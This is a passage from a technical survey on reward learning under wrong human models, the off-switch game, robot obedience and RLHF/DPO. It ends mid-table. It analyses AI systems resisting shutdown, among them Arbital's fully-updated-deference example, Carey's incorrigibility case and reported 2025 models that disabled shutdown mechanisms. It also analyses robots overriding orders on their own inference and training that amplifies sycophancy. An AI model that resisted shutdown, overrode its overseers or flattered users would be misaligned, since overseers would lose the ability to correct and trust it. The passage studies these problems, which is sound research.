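Even with unlimited data, a wrong estimate of β leads to a wrong estimate of the reward's size. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a planner that learns people's costs from their comparisons and must divide out an estimate of β. If the estimate is β̂, the error in the learned costs is a fraction |β̂ − β|/β̂ of their true value. Underestimating β is therefore worse here than overestimating it by the same factor, since assuming half the true β gives an error of 100%, while assuming twice the true β gives an error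 of 50%.

Misjudging the overseer's reliability, β, matters whenever the learner weighs the inferred reward against something measured independently, such as money or battery charge. Suppose A is really worth 1 more than B but costs 1.5 more to fetch. A learner that assumes half the true β values the difference at 2 and fetches A at a loss. A learner that assumes twice the true β values it at 0.5 and correctly leaves A, but it would also leave A if the extra cost were 0.7, when fetching it would be worthwhile.

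### Errors elsewhere in the model

β is only one part of the learner's model of a person. The model also includes a discount factor, which sets how much a reward loses in value for each step of delay, and a description of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, nearly all natural models lose the guarantee of finding the right policies, even with unlimited data. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) confirms that for a wide class of models this holds however small the error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the robustness to β in a longer treatment.

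Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.4, so a reward of 2 one step away is worth 0.8 to them now. They choose a reward of 1 now over the later reward. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the later reward is worth less than 1.11 to the person. Observing the same choice a thousand more times would only make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead a learner to infer either a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the learner assumes. Their negative result is for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and any positive error, however small, there is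 a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that error in every situation and under every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs this person by changing behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. If the learner has seen someone steer at 12.3 degrees, the constructed person's probability of steering at different angles has a very narrow spike at 12.3 degrees under some rewards. The narrow spike hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it completely changes what that one observation implies. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist.

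Hong and colleagues' positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Then the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the human model's average error over the situations the person visits. A smaller c makes this bound weaker. For a single comparison under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the curvature is 0.20 when the two options' rewards differ by 1 but only 0.007 when they differ by 5, so comparisons with obvious answers can make the bound about thirty times weaker. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

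Hong and colleagues simulated people who were myopic or had false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the learner's model of them. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were near-optimal pilots misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved steadily as its model moved closer to the players' real behaviour. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar trend for comparisons in a small synthetic environment, where larger errors in the learner's beliefs about the situation tended to make the reward harder to recover and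 more feedback made it easier.

Hong and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of a wrong discount factor, which seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's negative results, but the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a few parameters describe the reward and that the data determine a single answer. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can still find a reward that explains the behaviour. They point out that their negative results may not hold when the set of possible rewards is restricted.

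### Options the person never had

To compute the normalising term, the learner must know which options the person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because he hasn't noticed a cheaper and larger bag. If a robot assumes he saw both, it concludes that he likes flashy packaging and paying more.

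They simulated such errors in four grid environments containing lava. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration available, so all the mistakes came from the robot's assumption about which demonstrations were available. The table shows how much worse the robot did on average than a robot with the correct list of available demonstrations. A negative number means the wrong list helped.

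| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's list of options | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

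Swapping the robot's list and the person's list turns one of the first two rows into the other. If the person would give the same demonstration with either list, the swap also reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that when both assignments of the lists are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

In the last row, the person's demonstration may be the worst item on the robot's list. One simulated person had only poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list also included shorter routes with less lava that the person could not take, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava. A larger β makes the robot more confident in this false inference, while a smaller positive β reduces its confidence without correcting the error.

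Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, because this makes the helpful error in the second row more likely and the disastrous one in the last row less likely. A long list also makes the error in the fourth row, the shopper's case, more likely. They drew most of the lists at random, but when they simulated people who considered only routes ending at the goal, adding a route that such people would overlook caused a regret of 0.67.

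### A separate β for each comparison or feature

A learner that knows where its overseer is weak need not lower β everywhere. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the learner uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how abruptly it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The estimate concerns the answer the person chose rather than the question, so someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps full weight.

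Horter and colleagues trained a model on data in which biased answers beat unbiased ones three times out of four. With a single lower β, the model would still have favored the biased answers. With separate β values, it picked the unbiased answer more often and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The method relied on information beyond the labels, including twenty annotated examples of each bias to correct the judging model and a validation set to choose k and θ.

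A low β weakens a suspect comparison early in training but can give it more influence than a trusted one later. In gradient training, a comparison pushes the two rewards apart with a force of β/(1 + exp(β × gap)). At a gap of 5, the force is 0.007 for a fully trusted comparison (β = 1) and 0.055 for one with a β of 0.3. Using an exponent of 0.3 instead would reduce the force to 0.002.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, assign a β to each feature of a task. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and asks the person to compare routes that differ in how close they come to people. In simulation, this gave 13% more reward than the standard method after five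 questions and 11% more after ten, averaged over 20 configurations. If the robot discarded what it had learned about a feature that the person had taught well, it started out worse and needed more answers to recover.

Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature to attend to, and set β to zero for every other feature when interpreting the answer. In simulations with one badly taught feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. In a study with 12 people, discarding the badly taught features and directing people's attention each improved the learned reward after ten questions. The robot in that study was told which features had been badly taught, so the results don't include any harm from misidentifying them.

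### The expected loss from a wrong exponent

How far a learner should lean towards underestimation depends on what each error costs. Let F be the cost of following the overseer when the overseer is wrong, and R the cost of refusing when the overseer is right. The expected loss is

F × P(follows and the overseer is wrong) + R × P(refuses and the overseer is right)

Raising the exponent makes the learner follow more often, which increases the first term and decreases the second.

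Take prior odds of 10 to 1 for B, an overseer with an accuracy of 0.7 who favours A, and a learner that assumes 0.9 and picks whichever option it considers likelier. The learner switches to A once 9^(η × lead) exceeds 10. It should switch once the true odds for A exceed F/R. Making the two thresholds coincide gives

η = 0.39 × log 10 / (log 10 + log(F/R))

where 0.39 is the exponent that gets the odds right.

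| Cost of wrongly following : cost of wrongly refusing | Best exponent | Lead at which the learner switches to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.19 | 6 |

A learner that can compare its odds with F/R directly should leave the exponent at 0.39 and account for the costs in its decision rule. The exponent should be adjusted for the costs only when whatever acts on the learner's belief ignores them, as when a robot pursues the option it rates highest.

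The overseer's reliability is usually uncertain too. In the earlier normal example, the learner assumed its four signals had a noise variance of 1, but suppose the true variance may be 16. An exponent of 1 is right for the accurate overseer and 1/16 for the noisy one. The table gives the average squared error of the learner's estimate, first when its prior is correct and then when the true values are centred on 3 instead of 0.

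| Prior | Exponent | Accurate overseer | Noisy overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| Correct | 1/16 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Centred 3 too low | 1 | 0.56 | 2.96 |
| Centred 3 too low | 1/16 | 6.41 | 6.56 |

With a correct prior, trusting the noisy overseer fully adds 1.80 to the error, while discounting the accurate one adds only 0.45. The error from over-trusting grows with the noise, whereas a learner that under-trusts can do no worse than its prior. This supports the advice of Ghosal and colleagues. If the learner must commit to one exponent, the best choice is 1 divided by the average noise variance, with each case weighted by its probability and by how much errors matter in it. With a 10% chance that the overseer is noisy and equal stakes, the exponent is 0.40. It falls to 0.11 if errors matter ten times as much when the overseer is noisy, and rises to 0.86 if they matter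 ten times as much when the overseer is accurate.

The advice fails when the prior is badly centred. The discounting learner then has more than ten times the trusting learner's error when the overseer is accurate, and more than twice the error even when the overseer is noisy.

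## When to follow an order and when to act on an inference

An overseer's signal is sometimes an order, such as "stop" or "do this instead". A robot can obey the order, or it can treat it as evidence about what the person wants and act on its own conclusion. The second approach lets the robot correct the person's mistakes, but also lets it overrule a person who was right.

### The off-switch game

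*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot wants whatever the human wants, but it doesn't know how much she would value an action it is considering. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can defer, proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

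Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. If the human never errs, deferring is worth 8, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If she errs with probability e, deferring is worth 8(1 − e) − 6e = 8 − 14e. This is more than 2 when e is below about 43%, so the robot should defer even if she is right only 60% of the time.

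When the human approves, the robot does what it would have done anyway, so any benefit of deferring comes from her vetoes. Deferring therefore beats acting exactly when the robot would judge stopping to be better after a veto. If she errs 10% of the time, a veto lowers the probability that the action is good from 80% to 31%, and acting despite the veto would lose 17.7 on average.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Loss if it is bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if the error rate is below |
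|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 2 | 8 − 14e | 43% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.6 | 9.9 − 10.2e | 3% |
| 80% | 5 | 7 | 8 − 9e | 11% |

In the second row, the robot is overconfident. Suppose the true probability is still 80% and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot estimates the value of deferring at 8.9 and of acting at 9.6, so it acts. Acting earns 2 on average, while deferring would have earned 6.6. The robot knows exactly how reliable the human is, so its only mistake is in its prior. To make it obey her veto, a designer would have to raise the likelihood of her answer to a power of about 1.6, which compensates for the bad prior by treating her as more reliable than she is.

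In the third row, a bad action does little harm. Deferring to a human who errs 30% of the time yields 5.3, which is 1.7 less than acting. Refusing to defer to a faultless human would lose only 1, so deferring to an unreliable person is the larger mistake here. When the loss is 30, refusing to defer to a faultless human is the larger mistake, because it loses 6, while deferring to someone who answers by tossing a coin loses 1.

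Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This holds however confident the robot is, although at 99% confidence the benefit is only 0.3. If the robot is completely certain, deferring is optimal only if the human is faultless. In their example, a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car should not get an off switch.

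A human who follows the Boltzmann model errs less often when more is at stake. With a β of 0.1, she vetoes 27% of actions worth +10 but approves only 5% of those worth −30. Deferring to her is then worth 5.6 on average, against 2 for acting without asking. If the bad actions are worth only −5, she approves 38% of them, and deferring is worth 5.5, against 7 for acting. The robot should therefore ask her about actions that could do serious harm and go ahead with those that could do only minor harm.

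A designer can make a robot more likely to defer by making it more uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants and overestimates the noise. The robot deferred more readily but learned less about which actions were worth proposing. It was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty was correct, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

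### Two kinds of human error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers settle the robot's decision, whatever the shape of its beliefs and whatever pattern the human's errors follow. They are the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probabilities that the human answers correctly in each case. The value of deferring is

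P(good) × P(she approves a good action) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she approves a bad action) × average loss

(The theorem as printed has the probability that she stops a bad action in the last term, but the proof has the correct version.)

Separating the two error rates matters because only false negatives, the wrong vetoes, can make deferring worse than acting. A human who approves everything leaves the robot no worse off than if it had not asked. In the example with a loss of 5, deferring is worth 7.5, slightly more than acting, if the human misses half of the bad actions but never vetoes a good one. Deferring is worth only 4 if the human catches every bad action but vetoes half of the good ones.

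The human can make errors even when her reasoning is sound. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a perfectly rational human who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows which version the deletion code was written for.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
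| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the robot always defers, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the robot asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst outcome of running old code is −1.

Garber and colleagues prove that a robot can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less.

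### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to ask, whereas Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order in every round. The robot can ignore the order, and it learns what the human wants from all the orders so far. They define its obedience as the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects to earn over following the order.

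Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time has ordered A seven times and B three times, and now orders B. The same option is best throughout. An obedient robot does B. A robot that starts with an even prior and knows the person's accuracy has now seen seven orders for A and four for B, which gives odds of about 13 to 1 that A is best, so it does A. As orders accumulate, this robot becomes nearly certain which option is best. Its obedience approaches 70%, because it follows only the correct orders, and its autonomy advantage approaches 30% of the difference in value between the options. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the advantage would approach 40% of that difference, but the robot would need more orders to get there.

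Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which acts on the average of its posterior, does at least as well in expectation as an obedient one. They also prove that it obeys every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning she always gives the best order. If she never errs, her order is the best action under every set of preferences the robot still considers possible, so it is also the best action on average. A robot whose human sometimes errs eventually learns enough to notice. Both results require the robot's model to be correct.

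The simulations used ten possible actions per round, each described by ten features, and a human with a β of 0.5. The robot earned more than an obedient robot would have, and it became less obedient until it followed only the best orders. When the human was noisier, its advantage over the obedient robot grew more slowly but ended higher.

### When the robot misjudges the human's rationality

The simulated robot used maximum likelihood without a prior, so it acted on the preferences that made the orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β changes only the scale of the rewards it infers.

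A Bayesian robot also has a prior over the size of the reward, so it can't rescale the reward freely. Suppose its prior odds are 4 to 1 that B is better than A by 1 rather than worse by 1, and the human orders A. The order multiplies the odds for A by exp(β). At β = 1 this factor is 2.7, so the robot still prefers B and disobeys. At β = 2 it is 7.4, and the robot obeys. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys at any positive β, because the single order favours A.

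A tempered posterior approaches maximum likelihood as the likelihood exponent grows. The maximum-likelihood robot therefore gives the prior no weight, which is why a wrong β does not affect it. Ignoring the prior also makes the robot obedient at the start. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot of this general kind would follow the human's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot will too. They see this as giving people the benefit of the doubt. But the robot has no prior to counteract a mistaken first order, and a wrong β does affect it if the designer fixes the size of the reward in advance, as Ghosal and colleagues did.

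Assuming that a person is more rational may not be enough to make a robot with a strong prior follow that person's signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The only good next move for the first shape is to place a block at the side, while for the second, the side and the top are equally good. If the person places a block at the side, a robot that assumes perfect rationality gives that move a probability of 1 if the person wants the first shape and one half if they want the second. The move therefore only doubles the odds of the first shape. A robot that initially gave the second shape a probability above two thirds will still build it, and the person has no move that would stop it.

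The robot in this example assumes the person is working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person chose the move partly to tell it something. A block at the side can then be clear evidence that the person wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have placed the block on top.

### Missing and extra features

A wrong list of features causes more trouble than a wrong β. Suppose a robot describes coffee only by its temperature and assumes that hotter is either always better or always worse. If a person orders warm coffee, the robot serves it either hot or cold, because no preference in its model makes warm the best choice. Adding the square of the temperature to the model would let the robot represent a preference for something in between.

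Milli and colleagues ran simulations that varied the number of features in the robot's model. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it would have with the right model, and sometimes earned less reward than an obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, because it had more ways to explain an order, and still gained the full autonomy advantage. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

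The robot can also test whether its model is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate of what the person wants. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should pass this check almost every time, because it follows any first order that some set of preferences could justify. If the share of passes is not close to 100%, the robot treats its model as wrong and keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. In simulations, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

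Ten orders are a small sample. A faulty model that can explain 90% of orders will explain all ten about 35% of the time. The test also detects only orders that the model can't explain, so if a person always orders the longer of two answers, and length is one of the robot's features, the robot passes the test and learns the bias.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives another case that the test misses. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat two different actions as one, so that the human always orders the better action and the robot always carries out the worse one. The robot's model predicts the human's orders perfectly, so the robot passes the test and never shuts down if shutting down is the better action.

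### Whether uncertainty secures deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's incentive to defer to a human comes from its uncertainty about what she wants and its belief that she is good at choosing it. Some researchers hoped this would solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable system that lets people turn it off. Milli and colleagues think some disobedience is desirable in the long run, but they want robots to err towards obedience for now. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate between Milli and colleagues, who consider such disobedience a feature, and Carey, who considers it a bug.

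Carey's main example is a robot that can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The robot considers the two values equally likely, and the human knows which is right. In one game out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about the value, but it prefers the risky action either way, so an order to stop doesn't change its choice. It loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can gain in the other games.

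If the robot's software forces it to obey a shutdown order, the human can get an average of 0.9 from the game. But the losses return if a faulty robot finds a way to avoid situations in which the human can shut it down. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module.

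Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that deference can fail without any programming error. A robot assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its owner, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants, but less than 40 if it misleads more than about 1.2% of the time. Her answer could mislead because she mishears the question or says yes to a hotel she doesn't really want.

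Neth adds that learning from Alice's answer differs from deferring to it. Under standard assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average, so the robot has no reason to avoid hearing her answer. Deferring also commits the robot to doing what she says. If her answers mislead 2% of the time, the robot may hear her refusal and book the hotel anyway.

Even a robot's willingness to listen depends on assumptions. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. A robot may also avoid information if it isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly. That doubt is reasonable, because exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in many realistic problems.

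If the robot's prior is right, ignoring Alice in the hotel example loses at most 0.5 out of 40.5. Neth's objection is stronger when the prior is wrong. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. But once human signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over what people want, which Neth argues is presumably just as hard to specify.

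### Fully updated deference

Another objection is that a robot's uncertainty shrinks as it learns, so it has less reason to defer to a human even if she is as reliable as before. In the off-switch example with a possible loss of 30, a robot that is 80% sure the action is good defers to a human who errs up to 43% of the time. That limit falls to 3% when the robot is 99% sure, and to 0.3% when it is 99.9% sure.

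Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* takes this further. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the page as a reply from MIRI to CHAI. MIRI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI is Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, where much of the work on uncertain objectives began.

In Arbital's example, an AI considers three possible objectives and starts pursuing the first. When its programmers move to shut it down, it concludes that the first objective is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose a compromise between those two would be worth 4, whichever is right. If the AI shuts down, the programmers, who know the right objective, will achieve an outcome worth 6. If these were its only options, it would shut down. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the right objective, and then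 pursue that objective more capably than the programmers could, for an outcome worth 10. If pursuing a wrong objective is worth 0, the AI will resist shutdown when it thinks its chance of identifying the right one is above 60%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

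Making the AI's uncertainty impossible to resolve may not keep it deferring to people. According to Arbital, the AI defers only because it believes that people's behaviour reflects the right objective, and in that case it can learn the objective by watching them. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI averages over it and acts as if the average were its objective. An AI that can foresee this may resist shutdown from the start.

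If the AI's prior is good enough, none of this is a problem, because the AI will reliably learn what people want and resist shutdown only when resisting is better for them. Arbital accepts that such a prior would largely solve the alignment problem, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether designers can write one. In the simulations with missing features, a fairly simple error made robots disobey when they should have obeyed, which is evidence against relying on such a prior. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the related difficulty that the off-switch result assumes the AI is already trying to maximise what a human values, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

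### Bounded rationality and incomplete preferences

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) connects the off-switch game to how machines learn preferences in practice. Before the robot decides, the human sends it a set of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. She has trouble telling similar options apart, so some of her comparisons are wrong. The robot estimates her preferences from these comparisons, then adopts a new recipe, keeps the old one, or lets her choose.

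Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human sometimes errs, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Uncertainty alone isn't sufficient, because she may be too unreliable. If communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences won't defer even if she never errs.

In 1,000 simulations with thirty noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of its overseer's preferences never deferred. Three robots that represented their uncertainty in different ways all deferred in some cases, and the differences between them were fairly small. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that even a rough representation of uncertainty is much better than none.

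This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' finding that the most obedient robot also kept only a single estimate, because a robot can follow orders readily and still never ask for them. Their robot had already received the order, which changed its estimate before it acted. The robot in the signalling game has to decide whether to ask, and if it treats its estimate as certain, it expects to gain nothing from the answer.

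*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a human who can't rank some of the options. One holiday may be cheaper and another more interesting, and she may have no view about whether price or interest matters more. If the robot makes her choose anyway, she may give different answers on different days, and the robot will conclude that she is unreliable.

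Suppose the overseer can't rank the options in half of the questions and answers those at random, but always answers the rest correctly. A robot that assumes every question has a right answer may estimate her accuracy at 75%. In the off-switch example with a loss of 5, it would then refuse to defer to her, even on questions she always gets right. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't compare two options, so that the robot doesn't mistake indecision for error.

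### Deference as a separate rule

Designers can also make obedience to shutdown orders independent of the robot's estimate of what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with separate safety objectives that the robot ranks above its task. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues likewise give shutdown instructions lexical priority, which means that the robot considers its task only when choosing among options that comply with the instruction.

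Language models don't reliably follow such a rule. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several leading 2025 models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown came in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's messages.

A robot that always obeys shutdown orders doesn't weigh how reliable the human is. If it wrongly stops an action worth 10, it loses 10, and if it rightly stops one worth −30, it avoids a loss of 30. With these values, obeying every order is better on average than ignoring them all if more than a quarter of the orders are justified. But a self-driving car that follows this rule will also stop when a toddler presses the switch, so the designer has to decide in advance who can reach the switch.

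## Training language models on human preferences

Chatbots learn what people want mostly from comparisons rather than instructions. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training on many such choices makes the model write more answers like the ones raters prefer. Several settings control how much weight training gives to the raters' choices. The most important is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

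### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that already writes fluent answers. Engineers first fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to the raters' choices. They usually assume the Boltzmann model with a rationality coefficient β of 1. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without any restraint, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite many cases of such collapse, in which the text became repetitive and less fluent. Engineers therefore add a penalty, and training maximises

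(average reward under π) − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the same for the trained model, and λ is the KL coefficient. To find the best π, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

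λ log Z − λ × KL(π, π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π\*. The best model is proportional to the starting model times exp(reward/λ). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to agents that take a sequence of actions.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula to skip the reward model. Any language model has an implied reward of λ log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a question. The constant cancels when a rater compares two answers, so engineers can put the implied rewards into the Boltzmann model and train the language model directly on the loss −log σ(u). Here u is the implied reward of the answer the rater picked minus that of the other one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) is the probability that the Boltzmann model assigns to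 the rater's choice.

### The penalty as an exponent

π\* has the form of a tempered posterior. The starting model is the prior, exp(r) is the likelihood, and 1/λ is the exponent. Korbak and colleagues read it this way, and it also solves the decision problem of Bissiri and colleagues, with minus the reward as the loss.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time. The fitted gap in reward is log(7/3) = 0.85, so training multiplies the odds that the model gives A rather than B by exp(0.85/λ). At λ = 1 the factor is 7/3, the same as for one verdict from an overseer who is 70% accurate. At λ = 0.1 the factor is about 4,800, as if ten such verdicts had all favoured A.

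The analogy with Bayesian updating is incomplete. If 70% of comparisons favor one answer, the trained model would be the same whether there were ten comparisons or ten thousand, but a Bayesian learner would be far surer after ten thousand. The "posterior" here is how often the model should write each answer, not how likely that answer is to be the better one.

Another difficulty is that assuming raters are less reliable can give them more influence. Halving the assumed β doubles the fitted reward gap, as in the earlier example, so the trained model would favour A more strongly unless λ also doubled.

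With DPO, the penalty can also fail to restrain the model. If each pair of answers has only one comparison, the loss keeps falling as u grows, whatever the value of λ. Only the end of training, or the effect of other pairs on the same network, then stops u from growing.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation so far gives little help in choosing λ. It also doesn't explain why, in RLHF experiments, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

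### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model only estimates human preferences, so training favors answers that the reward model overrates as well as those that deserve their score. Suppose a user states a false belief in a question. Half of the starting model's answers correct the user and get a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 95% of these get 0. The remaining 5% are unusually warm and well phrased, and they get 4.

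| 1/λ | Average reward | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 44% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 58% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 95% |

As training gets stronger, the average reward keeps rising, but the answers first get better and then much worse, a pattern called reward over-optimisation. Agreeing answers have an average reward of only 0.2, so gentle training makes them rarer. Stronger training favours the few that score 4, because exp(4/λ) grows much faster than exp(1/λ) as λ falls.

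Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. Training makes a trait such as agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/λ) is higher among answers with the trait than among answers without it. This amounts to comparing average rewards when λ is large, but depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers when λ is small. How common the trait becomes also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with the false belief 1% of the time, training at 1/λ = 1 would raise that to only 1.4%.

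Their analysis also covers best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward. In the example, agreement falls to 15% with four samples and rises to 92% with a hundred.

A penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't separate the mistaken part of the reward from the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments that compared an explicit penalty with stopping training early at the same KL divergence. Models trained with the penalty scored higher on the learned reward but no higher on the true reward.

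### Correcting for flipped labels

If the raters' errors are random and their rate is known, engineers can allow for them in the loss. Suppose that every careful rater would prefer A to B, but that a fraction ε of the labels are the wrong way round. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed label smoothing in 2023. It gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite label a weight of ε:

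(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) + ε × loss(opposite label)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead:

[(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss with clean labels. A third method includes the flips in the likelihood, so the probability of the recorded label becomes (1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u).

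The table compares the methods on one pair with ε = 0.2. The first three rows show how strongly one label pushes the model towards the recorded winner, omitting a common factor of λ. The last row shows the probability for A that the model settles on if many people label the pair and 80% of the labels favour A.

| Model's current probability for the recorded winner | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Flips in the likelihood |
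|---|---|---|---|---|
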